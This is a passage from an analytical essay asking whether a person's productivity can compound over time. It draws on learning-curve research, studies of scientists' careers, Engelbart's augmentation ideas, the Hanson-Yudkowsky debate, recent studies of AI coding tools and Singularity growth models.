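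The power law may describe groups better than individuals. In 2000 Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort fitted curves to individual learners and found that an exponential law described them better, and that the power law had come from averaging. Suppose two people start with the same gap between their current time and their best possible time. One halves her gap every ten repetitions, and the other every hundred. Their average gap halves after 26 repetitions, takes 74 more to halve again, and then takes 100 more. The average gap shrinks by a smaller percentage per repetition as practice goes on, although each person's percentage stays constant.

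"Exponential" is a confusing word here because it refers to the shrinking gap between the time a task takes and the least time it could take. For example, a task might take ten minutes at first and never less than four, with the time above four minutes halving every 100 repetitions.

| Repetitions so far | Minutes per task | Tasks per hour | Gain in tasks per hour over the last 100 repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|
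| 0 | 10.0 | 6.0 | |
| 100 | 7.0 | 8.6 | 43% |
| 200 | 5.5 | 10.9 | 27% |
| 300 | 4.8 | 12.6 | 16% |
| 400 | 4.4 | 13.7 | 9% |
| 500 | 4.2 | 14.3 | 4% |
| Limit | 4.0 | 15.0 | |

The gap between a person's productivity and its upper limit shrinks by the same percentage each time, so productivity grows by a smaller percentage each time and levels off rather than growing exponentially.

Productivity is capped only because the time per task can't fall below four minutes. If that minimum were zero, then under the same law the time per task would halve and productivity would double every 100 repetitions, which is exponential growth. The minimum for making a cigar is above zero because hands take time to move, but nobody knows what it is for proving a theorem.

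Evans, Brown and colleagues (2018) later pointed out in *Refining the Law of Practice* that both laws assume improvement slows steadily, which is sometimes clearly not the case. In a clear majority of the task types they examined, the data supported a "delayed" exponential law, in which learners improve slowly at first. During the delay, a learner's gains can grow from one session to the next, which she could easily mistake for the start of compounding.

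### Plateaus and leaps

These laws describe someone who keeps doing the same task, but people often change how they do it. Gray and Lindstedt (2017), in *Plateaus, Dips, and Leaps*, reanalysed two classic studies of individual performance. They found stretches where a person stopped improving or even got worse, and then leapt ahead. They suggest that she may be inventing a new method during these stretches, which can slow her down until she masters it.

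Destefano and Gray's *Where Should Researchers Look for Strategy Discoveries* describes the same irregularity in nine people learning the video game Space Fortress. The group's average did not represent any one player's progress. Destefano and Gray acknowledge that time of day, stress and motivation could cause some of the fluctuation, but they think discovering new strategies explains part of it.

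Slumps can also have an outside cause. *Non-random Deviations from the Power Law of Practice* (2009), a long-running study of a simple assembly task, traced one slump to a mismatch between a person's level of skill and the surroundings in which they used it. For instance, a worker who has become faster might find that her parts bin is now too far away, and she would have to move it because more practice wouldn't solve the problem.

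Each new method starts a new curve with a higher limit, so someone who keeps finding better methods need not level off. Suppose every new method doubles her productivity. If she finds one every five years, her productivity grows exponentially and reaches 256 times its starting level after forty years. But if each method takes twice as long to find as the last, she might find them in years 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31, and finish the same forty years at only 32 times her starting level. In that case, her productivity just after each discovery is 2 times its starting level in year 1, 4 times in year 3 and 8 times in year 7, always one more than the number of years, so repeated doublings can produce linear growth.

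The leaps may also run out. Someone who types with two fingers at 25 words a minute might learn to touch-type at 70, and then to use a court reporter's stenotype machine at 200. Each leap nearly triples her speed. A third such leap would take her to about 560 words a minute, far faster than people normally speak, so it would hardly help her transcribe them. She could still become more productive by writing something better than transcripts, but a typing test would no longer measure her progress.

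The evidence for leaps weakens the case for a ceiling, because a plateau in someone's record doesn't show that she has reached her limit. The evidence doesn't show that productivity compounds, though, because the next leap may be smaller or take longer to come, and results from nine players of one game can't establish what happens over forty years.

### Scientists' careers

Some scientists do speed up for decades. Petersen and Riccaboni (2012), in *Persistence and Uncertainty in the Academic Career*, counted the papers of 300 physicists: the 100 most cited, another 100 who were also highly cited, and 100 assistant professors at leading American departments. They fitted each physicist's total number of papers after *t* years with the formula

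total papers = *A* × *t*^α

A physicist publishes at a steady rate if α is 1 and speeds up if it is higher. The average α was 1.42 in the most-cited group, 1.44 in the second group and 1.30 among the assistant professors.

This is acceleration, but much slower than exponential growth. If α is 1.42, papers per year grow in proportion to *t*^0.42, so the growth rate falls from about 4 per cent in year 10 to 2 per cent in year 20 and 1 per cent in year 40. A physicist on this curve would double her yearly output between year 2 and year 10, but would not double it again until about year 54. She would publish 79 per cent more in year 40 than in year 10.

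Most scientists probably do worse than this. Two-thirds of the sample had already become highly cited, and Petersen and Riccaboni concentrated on the growth phase of careers because the end is hard to analyse. They also used plain counts of papers, which rise partly because everyone now publishes more. In computer science, the average number of papers a professor published each year rose by roughly one per decade for 45 years. If physics is similar, a physicist's publication rate could have risen just because the field's average did.

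The computer science figure comes from *The misleading narrative of the canonical faculty productivity trajectory* (Way, Morgan and colleagues, 2016). They collected about 200,000 publications by 2,453 professors in the United States and Canada, and corrected the counts for the general rise in publication rates. On average, yearly output peaked about five years after a professor was hired, fell slowly for another five years and then stayed roughly constant.

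Only a fifth of the 1,091 professors who had worked for 10 to 25 years followed this path, with output that rose early and then declined more slowly. For two-thirds, a line with a bend did not fit the record clearly better than a straight line. The most productive year was most often the fifth year, but some professors published most in their first year and others in their latest.

A straight line doesn't rule out slow exponential growth. At 2 per cent a year, output rises by 49 per cent over twenty years, but the curve hardly bends, and yearly paper counts are very noisy. Growth at the rate Hamming's rule requires would be much easier to see. A professor who published two papers in year 10 would publish 64 in year 30. If only one professor in a hundred did this and the rest stayed at two, the average would rise by about 31 per cent, yet Way and colleagues found it roughly flat after year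 10. Their data also leave out people who had retired or left academia before 2011, which should make long careers look more productive than they are.

Hamming could answer that a paper count misses growth in the importance of the work, but citations, a crude measure of importance, show no sign of that growth. Way and colleagues cite a finding by Sinatra and others that a scientist's highest-impact paper, measured by citations, is equally likely to be any of her publications. If the impact of each paper kept growing exponentially, the best one would usually be among the last.

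*Universal productivity patterns in research careers* (Sunahara, Perc and Ribeiro, 2023) is the largest of these studies. It covers 8,493 researchers in 56 disciplines, all holders of a Brazilian fellowship awarded to the country's scientific elite. Sunahara and colleagues grouped the careers by how output changed over time, without choosing the patterns beforehand. Output peaked once in 39 per cent of careers, more often near the middle than early on. It kept rising in 35 per cent, although in some of these it was levelling off.

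The proportions depend heavily on how long people had been working:

| Years since doctorate | Rising or levelling off | Single peak |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 14 | 45% | 27% |
| More than 24 | 19% | 65% |

Sunahara and colleagues checked whether this could be because younger scientists are different by looking at the early years of the senior researchers. Rising output had been nearly as common among them at that stage. Only a small fraction of those whose output rose early kept increasing it, and most of the others later peaked. So someone whose output is still growing after twelve years has little reason to expect the growth to last another twenty.

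Sunahara and colleagues measured each year's output against the researcher's own average and typical variation. They could then compare the shapes of very different careers, but not the sizes of the gains. A rise from two papers a year to three can look the same as a rise from two to 30. They also adjusted for the growth of each discipline, so if better software helps everybody in a field publish twice as much, a researcher whose output doubles appears not to have improved.

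None of these three studies recorded working hours, so a scientist who publishes less after age 50 may be as productive as ever per hour of research. Way and colleagues cite evidence that professors work about as many hours after tenure as before, but spend much more of them on service such as committee work and less on research. Hamming had complained of the same thing at Bell Labs.

### Students, colleagues and luck

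A scientist's paper count also includes work by other people. In much of computer science, the first author is the lead researcher and the last is the senior researcher who supervises the group. Way and colleagues excluded journals and conferences that list authors alphabetically, and compared each professor's first three years with the next three. About 70 per cent were first author on a smaller share of their papers in the second period. If their output grew over those years, some of the growth may have come from their students' work.

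Petersen and Riccaboni estimated how the number of papers a physicist publishes in a year varies with how many different co-authors she has that year. Output rose roughly as the number of co-authors raised to the power of 0.68 for the most-cited group, and to a power slightly above 0.5 for the others. A physicist who doubled her co-authors would therefore publish about 60 per cent more if she were in the most-cited group, and a little over 40 per cent more otherwise.

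The estimate also implies that a physicist outside the top group could double her papers by working with almost four times as many people, even if she personally did no more than before. It can't prove that the extra co-authors cause the extra papers, since writing more papers also brings a person more co-authors. Sudden deaths provide better evidence because they are unrelated to anyone's research plans. Petersen and Riccaboni cite a study by Azoulay and colleagues, which found that the output of close collaborators fell by 5 to 8 per cent when a star scientist died unexpectedly. Losing one colleague therefore reduces output, though by less than the big differences between careers might suggest.

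Luck can produce acceleration too. Petersen and Riccaboni simulated 1,000 scientists of identical ability who competed for a fixed number of opportunities to publish. Scientists with better records were more likely to get the next opportunity. When only recent work counted, a tenth of the careers ended within the first 1 per cent of the maximum length. A few lucky scientists survived the early rounds and took most of the opportunities. Their α was above 2, so their output accelerated much faster than the average real physicist's.

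Each of these simulated stars had a record that appeared to compound, although none of them got better at research. The total number of opportunities was fixed, so they accelerated at the expense of others. This kind of growth depends on displacing competitors, and it stops when one person has all the opportunities.

### What pay can show

Earnings are another long record of working lives. In the typical pattern that Ben-Porath set out to explain, earnings rise more and more slowly and eventually fall, which looks like capped growth. But pay may be a poor guide to output, at least in research.

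The physicist William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor, studied researchers' productivity in 1957. According to an ecologist's blog post, *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot*, he observed that the best researcher in a laboratory probably earns only 50 to 100 per cent more than the average one but produces at least ten times as much. He thought employers should therefore hire the most productive people, even at much higher salaries.

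Suppose a tenfold difference in output corresponds to a twofold difference in pay, and the same relation holds as one person improves. If her output grew eightfold over a career, her pay would not quite double. A flat earnings curve could therefore hide a lot of improvement. It would be less likely to hide a thousandfold gain, which would raise her pay about eightfold after inflation.

Pay may well not track changes in a person's output over a career, because employers can see differences between two people more easily than gradual changes in one. Promotions and seniority also raise pay without any change in output. Earnings by age are consistent with a ceiling on output, but they would look much the same if output kept growing slowly.

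### Shockley's eight hurdles

Shockley's *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (1957) is mainly about how much researchers differ in output. It reports that some people publish at least fifty times as fast as others. Healthy adults don't differ that much in how fast they run a mile or speak, so Shockley looked for how small differences could produce such a large one.

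He suggested that publishing a paper is like clearing a series of hurdles. A researcher has to:

1. think of a good problem
2. work on it
3. recognise a worthwhile result
4. decide when to stop and write it up
5. write adequately
6. learn from criticism
7. submit the paper to a journal
8. persist in making any changes the journal wants

If a researcher must clear eight hurdles to publish a paper, her rate of publishing is proportional to the product of her chances of clearing each one. Someone who is 10 per cent better than a colleague at every hurdle publishes 2.1 times as much. Someone 20 per cent better publishes 4.3 times as much, and someone 50 per cent better publishes 25.6 times as much. To publish fifty times as much, a researcher has to be only about 63 per cent better at each hurdle.

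This makes large personal gains much easier to believe, because a researcher could become 25 times as productive without becoming twice as good at anything. This also suggests where to look for improvement, since someone who almost never submits her papers gains little from writing them better.

But a chance can't exceed 100 per cent, so a researcher can be 50 per cent more likely than average to clear each hurdle only if the average chance is at most two-thirds. The table shows a researcher who starts with a 50 per cent chance at each hurdle and closes a tenth of the remaining gap to 100 per cent every year.

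| Year | Chance of clearing each hurdle | Productivity | Growth over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 | 114% |
| 5 | 70% | 16 | 39% |
| 10 | 83% | 55 | 18% |
| 20 | 94% | 155 | 5% |
| 30 | 98% | 216 | 2% |
| 40 | 99% | 241 | 0.6% |
| Limit | 100% | 256 | 0% |

After ten years she is 55 times as productive as when she started, and her productivity is still growing at about the rate Hamming's rule requires. But she has already removed most of her failures, so she can never become even five times as productive as she is now. Her record so far would still give her good reason to think that her gains compound.

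At the limit, every problem she starts on becomes a paper, so her output depends on how many problems she can work on in a week. As in the earlier argument about wasted time, the possible gain depends on how much is wasted at first. If 255 out of 256 problems come to nothing, eliminating that waste can multiply her output by at most 256. Someone who starts with an 80 per cent chance of clearing each hurdle can multiply their output by only six.

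Some of the factors may have no such limit. A researcher who always chooses a good problem might still find a more important one, and better instruments could let her work on it faster. If one factor kept doubling every five years while the others stayed constant, the product would also double every five years. In the translator's case, the times for reading and drafting add up, so a fixed time for either one limits total output. Whether one unchanging ability limits overall growth therefore depends on whether the parts of a job add or multiply.

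The physicist Clarence Zener (1968) explicitly built limits into the model. He worked out how the number of independent factors affects the shape of the productivity distribution, assuming that each factor is spread evenly between zero and a maximum. With three factors, for example, a researcher with half the maximum of each would produce an eighth of the highest possible output. Zener (1970) later applied the same idea to entrepreneurs' incomes. But the limits are an assumption, and even if the model fit a group of researchers well, that wouldn't show that any of them had reached their limits.

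Measuring a laboratory's output at one point in time doesn't show how its members reached their different levels. Joo, Aguinis and Bradley, in *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal*, sort the distributions of individual output into four types and link each to a different process. They link the lognormal type, the lopsided pattern that Shockley reported, to "proportionate differentiation", in which people who already have more also gain more. But Shockley's hurdles produce the same pattern among people whose abilities never change, so the fiftyfold difference between two researchers may have existed when they were hired.

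## Whether better tools remove the limit

The typists, assembly workers and scientists in these records mostly used whatever tools their jobs supplied. Engelbart thought people could do far better if they set out to improve their tools. In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), written while he worked at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California, he started from the premise that a person can affect the world only through "limited motor channels", such as the hands and voice, and can learn about it only through limited senses. He wanted people to get more out of these channels, but did not propose to widen them.

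### A person and her tools as one system

Engelbart argued that nobody solves a complicated problem with these basic abilities alone. People think and act in small steps, and their culture gives them ways to arrange the steps so that they add up to something large. He sorted these aids into four kinds:

- artifacts, meaning physical objects, including those for handling symbols
- language, meaning the concepts a person thinks with and the symbols attached to them
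- methodology, meaning her procedures and strategies
- training, which makes her good at using the other three

He wanted to improve the trained person and her aids as a single system, and he counted language as one of those aids. For example, a schoolchild can multiply 47 by 86 on paper in a minute, but she would struggle with the Roman numerals XLVII and LXXXVI, although her brain is the same.

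Engelbart's main example was an imaginary writing machine, an electric typewriter with a pencil-shaped reader that copies any printed line the writer passes it over. At first it only saves her some retyping. But because it makes drafts easy to rearrange, she can write down her thoughts in any order and sort them out later. She can also keep more elaborate files, which let her handle more complicated arguments. Engelbart argued that a change in one low-level skill can spread to all the skills that use it, and that a new high-level method can use low-level abilities that had been useless before.

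This argument for compounding has no numbers. Even a long chain of improvements can add up to little if each one is much smaller than the last.

Engelbart (1963) also wanted to improve more than speed. In *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*, he counted better solutions as gains, along with solutions to problems that people previously couldn't solve. This last gain is hard to express as a percentage because there is no earlier solution time to compare it with. He thought the complexity of humanity's problems was growing even faster than its population and production. If so, people would need better tools just to keep up.

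He expected such equipment to arrive slowly if left to the market, with each small change in people's habits creating demand for the next machine. A research group that tested new tools and new ways of working together could speed this up considerably. His bootstrapping strategy was for the group to use the tools it built. For example, a team that built a text editor would use it to write the next editor, so each improvement should help with the next.

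### What the laboratory built

Hanson had cited Engelbart's laboratory in the 1996 argument and discussed it again in November 2008, during a long blog debate with Yudkowsky. The book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts.

According to Hanson, Engelbart understood earlier than almost anyone that computers were especially suited to improving one another, and knew in detail what the resulting tools would look like. His team built a working hypertext publishing system. In 1968 they gave the first public demonstration of the mouse to a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco, and also showed them interactive text, e-mail, video conferencing and hypertext links like those on today's web.

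Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson's main point was that the tools did not seem to have made the team radically productive, even at improving the tools themselves. He doubted that Engelbart would have done much better if he had travelled forward in time to see a modern computer. He thought a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that these usually come from a large community of people who build and use it.

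It's hard to say how much the loss of funding explains. If each member's productivity had been doubling every two years, the team could have lost three-quarters of its members and returned to its old output within four years. But that assumes the remaining quarter still had enough money to work with. Hanson also gave no figures for the team's productivity. The laboratory's history is good evidence against runaway growth, but it doesn't rule out a steady gain of, say, 10 per cent a year.

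### The UberTool dispute

Hanson used Engelbart as a test case for an imaginary company called UberTool. The company has found a set of tools that help improve one another, and plans to spend millions improving them over many rounds. It keeps the best versions for its own toolmakers. Eventually its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries.

Hanson accepted that such cycles exist. If toolmakers use lathes to make better drills and drills to make better lathes, both can improve quickly for a while. But he thought these bursts usually ran out soon, and that no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. He asked what would persuade an investor that UberTool's burst would be different. Engelbart had come closer to UberTool's plan than anyone else Hanson knew of, though Engelbart never suggested that his team might take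 over the world.

Yudkowsky replied that a computer might give its user a 10 per cent advantage at some problems, but that a computer mouse doesn't design better mice. *Seq Rerun Engelbart Insufficiently Recursive* summarises his view that the mouse made people more productive but did little to help them produce further gains.

Yudkowsky compared this to an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster without changing what they do. Suppose someone runs the compiler on itself and it becomes 20 per cent faster. If it can now search for more improvements in the same time, the next round might bring the total to 24 per cent and the one after that to 24.8 per cent. Each gain is a fifth of the one before, so the total never passes 25 per cent. Yudkowsky called this ratio *k*, which is 0.2 here. If *k* stays well below 1, the improvements soon die out.

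He wrote that things would have been different if each click of Engelbart's mouse had raised his IQ by one point.

Hanson doubted the figure of 10 per cent. He asked whether Yudkowsky really thought that an office worker with modern computers was only 10 per cent more productive than one with the non-computer tools of the 1950s, even at making better computer tools. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant computers as a way of increasing intelligence. He said that someone with a computer could obviously do a difficult integral much faster, but that he was interested only in gains that people could reinvest in better tools.

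Hanson also asked why only changes to the mind should count as recursive. Many innovations let people change something they previously could not, and each makes it easier to improve everything else. The objection is reasonable, since Hamming's program for writing programs saved him time on the next program without changing his brain.

### Does the same brain mean the same limit?

Yudkowsky thought Engelbart might have greatly overestimated how much of the work of writing is dealing with the typewriter. If Engelbart's estimate was ten times too high, an expected gain of 20 per cent would really be 2 per cent. The rest of the work is thinking of something worth writing, and a better text editor doesn't speed that up.

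His reply therefore assumes a fixed part, like the translator's reading speed in the earlier equations.

But a tool can shorten a task even if the brain doesn't change. Arabic numerals, for example, replace some difficult thinking with easy steps on paper. Engelbart hoped his writing machine would help in a similar way, since a writer who can see her ideas in a new order may have her next idea sooner. He may have been too optimistic about text editors, but the principle is sound. Anyone defending a ceiling has to show that there is some thinking no tool can shorten or take over, and that every new piece of work needs some of it.

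Removing the fixed part may not be enough either. Yudkowsky's own example was Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980. It used rules of thumb to design fleets for a war game, and it could apply those rules to the rules themselves. Eurisko became champion of the game. But although it could change far more of itself than a person can, it stopped finding useful changes, even with Lenat helping to weed out the bad ones.

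Yudkowsky also argued that Engelbart's team could not have pulled ahead of everyone else because a small team gets nearly all its hardware and software from outside. If it makes only 1 per cent of the progress it uses, a 50 per cent gain in its own productivity speeds up that progress by half a per cent. This is close to Hanson's view that tools depend on a large community. By this point the two men disagreed more about whether a machine intelligence would have the same problem than about Engelbart.

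### One jump or many

A tool that doubles someone's productivity once may not double it again. Looking at how long each improvement takes helps distinguish a one-time jump from compounding growth.

Suppose a team needs 12 months to build its first tool, and every tool makes the team 20 per cent faster at all its work, including building the next one. After ten tools, the team works 6.2 times as fast as at the start. How long this takes depends on whether each tool is harder to build than the last.

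| Work needed for each new tool | Time for the second | Time for the tenth | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the last | 10 months | 2.3 months | 5 years |
| 20% more than the last | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 40% more than the last | 14 months | 48 months | 22 years |

In the first row, growth is faster than exponential, and the formula reaches infinity after six years. In the second, the team's growing speed exactly offsets the growing difficulty, so growth is exponential, at 20 per cent a year. In the third, the tools still help build the next tool, but improvements come less and less often.

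Compounding therefore doesn't require each improvement to arrive sooner than the last.

The table also assumes that the team builds its own tools. If a software company sends a novelist a program every year that makes her 20 per cent faster, her productivity grows as in the second row. But each program gives her a one-time jump, as other people's faster chips did for the engineer running simulations, and her growth stops if the company stops sending them. Until then, her productivity record would look the same as if she had built the tools herself.

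### Individual output with AI tools

AI coding tools are a better test of Yudkowsky's reply than the mouse is, because they do some of the thinking.

In an early trial in 2025, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, studied 16 experienced developers working on software projects they knew well. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for, and those tasks took 19 per cent longer than the tasks done without it. The developers thought AI had made them faster. METR later tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools, but the results were hard to interpret because some developers were unwilling to do tasks without AI, and they were probably the ones who gained most from it.

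*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers a longer period, using a medium-sized software company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (sets of proposed code changes) from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, as measured by the number of pull requests merged, or accepted into the company's code.

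The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase in pull requests.

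To find out how much of this came from AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after she started using it with the change over the same months among co-workers whose AI use stayed the same. Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer began using AI, and rose further as she used it more. By April 2026 the two effects together had multiplied output by 1.46, according to their main estimate. The size of the effect is uncertain because the study did not randomly assign developers to use AI, and some other estimates of the average effect of adoption were only about 15 per cent.

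The 12 per cent is a one-time jump, and the further rise is much slower than exponential growth. He and colleagues call that rise consistent with a gain that compounds through use, but their equation relates output to the logarithm of the number of lines that AI has written for the developer so far. With the slopes they estimate, doubling that number goes with 2 to 3 per cent more pull requests. A developer who had used AI heavily for a year would need another year at the same pace to gain that much, then two more years for the next 2 to 3 per cent.

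This result depends partly on the choice of equation, and another part of the study is more favourable. Counted from each developer's first use of AI, output was 1.51 times its earlier level after three months, 1.55 times after six and 1.99 times after nine. But much better models came out over the same period, and He and colleagues could not separate their effect from that of the developers' growing experience with AI. When they tested an invented release, in a month when no new model came out, its apparent effect was as large as those of the real releases.

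The extra output also took much more computing. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on the main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose to about 1.7 times their earlier level. The company was spending roughly twelve times as much on the tool for each pull request. Part of that increase came from developers having only begun to use the tool in July, but there is little evidence here that each gain made the next one cheaper.

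He and colleagues regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry, because the company was enthusiastic about AI, put no limit on spending, and had many new projects. The gain was about 12 per cent in code from before 2022, too small to distinguish from zero, compared with 44 per cent in newer code. This may help explain why METR's developers, who worked on established projects, did so badly.

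### When checking takes longer than writing

The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as before, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. Each reviewer's load doubled, and the company changed its definition of review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

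The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. So careful human review grew roughly in line with the number of reviewers, regardless of how much code there was. The company kept up by carefully reviewing a smaller share of the work.

This doesn't seem to have caused an immediate disaster, since the share of changes that developers later reversed stayed low. But He and colleagues could not measure outages or how hard the code would be to maintain, and such problems can take years to appear.

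Speeding up one stage of the work can also raise final output by much less. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. The two figures would be consistent if coding made up 36 per cent of the work behind a release and everything else took as long as before. Coding 2.8 times as fast would then yield 30 per cent more releases, and even infinitely fast coding would yield only 56 per cent more. To exceed that, developers would have to speed up testing, design, and deciding what to build.

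AI therefore appears to have nearly tripled a developer's output when measured in lines of code, but the gain in releases is modest. Releases are the better measure because output in this debate means finished work, though one release can be much more valuable than another.

### How strong the feedback is now

AI research is the most favourable case for Engelbart's strategy, because the researchers use AI to improve AI. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to work out whether this feedback is strong enough to keep progress accelerating without more staff or computing power. They measured AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests.

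They estimate that for each improvement to start the next, a one-point rise in the index would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. In recent years, research effort and the efficiency of AI training methods have both roughly tripled annually. They therefore assume that 15 per cent more research eventually makes the methods 15 per cent more efficient, which raises the index by about one more point.

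The actual figure comes from a survey in which engineers at the AI company Anthropic said its models made them about four times as productive. Those models had gained about 16 points since early 2025, when studies had not yet shown a clear benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded.

At that rate, each point leads to a little over half a point more, which leads to about a third of a point, and so on, so one extra point from outside eventually becomes a little over two. In the terms of Yudkowsky's compiler, *k* has risen from 0.2 to nearly 0.6. That is a large return, but the process still can't sustain itself.

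Cunningham and colleagues stress that the calculation is very rough. They think the fourfold figure is probably too high, and METR's developers showed how wrong such impressions can be. If the true gain was twofold, the return is only about 4 per cent per point. But 9 per cent is an average over a period when the tools were becoming more useful, so the latest points may be worth more. Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

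They also expect spurts, because AI may speed up some parts of the research a great deal and others not at all. They use the same equation for this as for the translator.

Most people can't improve their AI tools as directly as AI researchers can. An architect who uses AI to design buildings faster helps improve the AI only by paying for it. She can use the time she saves to learn or to build tools for her own practice, and those gains may compound. But the largest improvements in her tools will come from other people's work, as they do for the novelist.

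### Whether agents' work belongs to one person

In July 2026 Jarred Sumner, the creator of the JavaScript toolkit Bun, described porting it in 11 days with about 50 agent workflows, in which AI programs did the work largely on their own. The agents added working hours beyond those in his own week, as copies of him would.

The evidence is his own account of one project. A port is also unusually easy to check, because the new version should do what the old one did and developers can run the same tests on both. The project shows how large a single jump in productivity can be. It would be evidence of compounding only if the agents also made his next project quicker, or let him take on a harder one in the same time.

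It is also unclear how much of the port to count as Sumner's output. Engelbart's framework gives one reason to count all of it. He observed that even writing a memo requires someone to plan, compose and distribute it, and also to decide which of these to do and when. He called this last ability the executive capability. A person who directs fifty agents exercises it on a large scale. If the person and her tools are one system, everything the system produces counts as her output.

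By the same reasoning, though, a factory manager would get credit for everything the factory produces. A better test, which nobody has run, would be to give the same agents to another competent developer. If she also finished the port in 11 days, that would suggest most of the gain came from the agents. If she took three months, or produced something that didn't work, that would suggest much of it came from Sumner's judgement and his knowledge of Bun.

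The answer also changes as output grows. Like Clemmensen's student, a developer whose agents write all the code is limited by her own part of the work. If she now spends an hour checking each change, she would have about three and a half seconds per change after her output doubled ten times. She could avoid this by letting the agents check their own work and reviewing only a sample, but then she would release most changes without seeing them.

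## What the individual case implies for Singularity growth models

A developer who lets her agents check their own work no longer limits how fast they produce it. Most early Singularitarians cared about this case, in which no one person limits progress, and they modelled the growth of technology, machines or whole societies. A limit on individuals counts against such a model only if its predicted growth depends on individuals continuing to improve, or if whatever replaces them has the same limit.

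### Three models of progress

Kurzweil accepted that any one technology levels off. A computing technology, such as the vacuum tube, improves slowly at first, then quickly, then hardly at all as engineers use up its potential, tracing an S-curve. Engineers then switch to another technology, such as the transistor, which follows its own S-curve, and the successive curves together form an exponential.

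This works only if new methods keep appearing on schedule, as in the earlier example of a person who finds a better method every five years. A society is more likely to manage this than a person, who has to refine the old method and develop the new one herself. In a society, one laboratory can make the last improvements to vacuum tubes while another develops transistors, and the engineers who master transistors needn't be the ones who spent their careers on tubes.

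Anders Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, puts Kurzweil's law into equations. Knowledge speeds up technology and technology adds to knowledge, which gives exponential growth. Kurzweil gets his "double" exponential by adding resources for computing that grow exponentially, independently of knowledge. Sandberg asks why greater knowledge would not also increase those resources, for instance by making society richer. If it did, he says, knowledge would reach infinity at a finite date, so Kurzweil's curve stays finite only because Kurzweil treats the growth of resources as independent of knowledge.

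The historical evidence for the law can also be interpreted in different ways. Theodore Modis collected turning points in evolution and history and fitted them to a single large S-curve, with the present about halfway up. Kurzweil plotted the same data and concluded that the rate of turning points was doubling every decade. Sandberg warns that recent events tend to look more important than old ones, and that one can easily pick the points that fit.

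Clemmensen's "Paths to the Singularity" describes progress as exponential most of the time, with an invention such as printing or the computer occasionally raising the rate. The Singularity comes when people cross a threshold that lets them produce the equivalent of further thresholds in rapid succession. Clemmensen stressed that this was an analogy and not even a "non-rigorous" mathematical model.

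Clemmensen gave three reasons for the growth between thresholds: more people contribute, each spends less time on necessities, and better tools help build the next ones. The gain from spending less time on necessities also runs out. If farming takes nine-tenths of a society's working hours, ending all farm work can multiply the time for everything else by ten only once. The other two sources of growth don't require anyone's brain to improve.

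Yudkowsky's model in "Staring into the Singularity" is the most explosive. Suppose human researchers double the speed of computers every two years, and then computers as capable as the researchers take over. Their first doubling takes two years. They now think twice as fast, so their next two years of work take one calendar year, and the two after that take six months:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

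The formula gives infinite computing power after four years. Yudkowsky called this projection pessimistic because it assumes the machines get faster but no better at thinking. Ord credits the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff with a similar model from 1985.

### A society can outgrow its members

Human societies have already sped up a great deal without much change in the human brain. Hanson fitted the history of world production with three periods of exponential growth. According to Sandberg, the doubling times were 224,000 years when people lived by hunting, 909 years when they farmed, and 6.3 years in the industrial era. (The last estimate looks too short, since it means growth of about 12 per cent a year, but the speed-up is enormous even without it.)

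A limit on each person therefore doesn't imply a limit on the society. People divide up the work and leave their results to others, so a society can know far more than any of its members. When Finney and colleagues discussed Vinge's ideas on the Extropians list in 1998, Damien Sullivan said that no one person could fully understand a Boeing 747. He thought companies were already superhuman in this sense. Even a levelling off of every individual's productivity at age 30 wouldn't refute the models of Kurzweil and Clemmensen.

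For the same reason, fast growth in world production does not imply fast growth in individual productivity. World production could double every few years while each worker improved by 1 per cent a year, or not at all.

But individual limits can still affect how fast a society grows. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted the growth of world population with a curve that reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Sandberg says that population followed such curves well until about 1970, then fell below them. Sergey Kapitza later removed the infinity by allowing for the limited speed of human reproduction. Pregnancy takes nine months, and raising and educating a child takes about twenty years, however rich or clever the society becomes.

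### Hanson's challenge to Vinge

Two years after his argument with Clemmensen, Hanson tried to get the list to examine Vinge's ideas in particular. He took Vinge to be claiming that progress speeds up when the processors that do the thinking, whether brains or computers, get faster. He objected that progress had sped up greatly over the past hundred thousand years even though brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had become vastly faster over the past century without speeding up progress much.

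The history of human societies supports Hanson's first objection, but it shows only that faster processors aren't necessary for faster progress, and they might still be sufficient. Finney answered the second objection by suggesting that computers were still too small a share of the world's total thinking power. If they kept improving, they would make up most of it within a few decades. Hanson replied that even then progress might double only every two years, which he wasn't sure was fast enough for Vinge's scenario. An economy that doubled every two years would grow 32-fold in a decade, so the two were partly arguing about how much growth counts as a Singularity.

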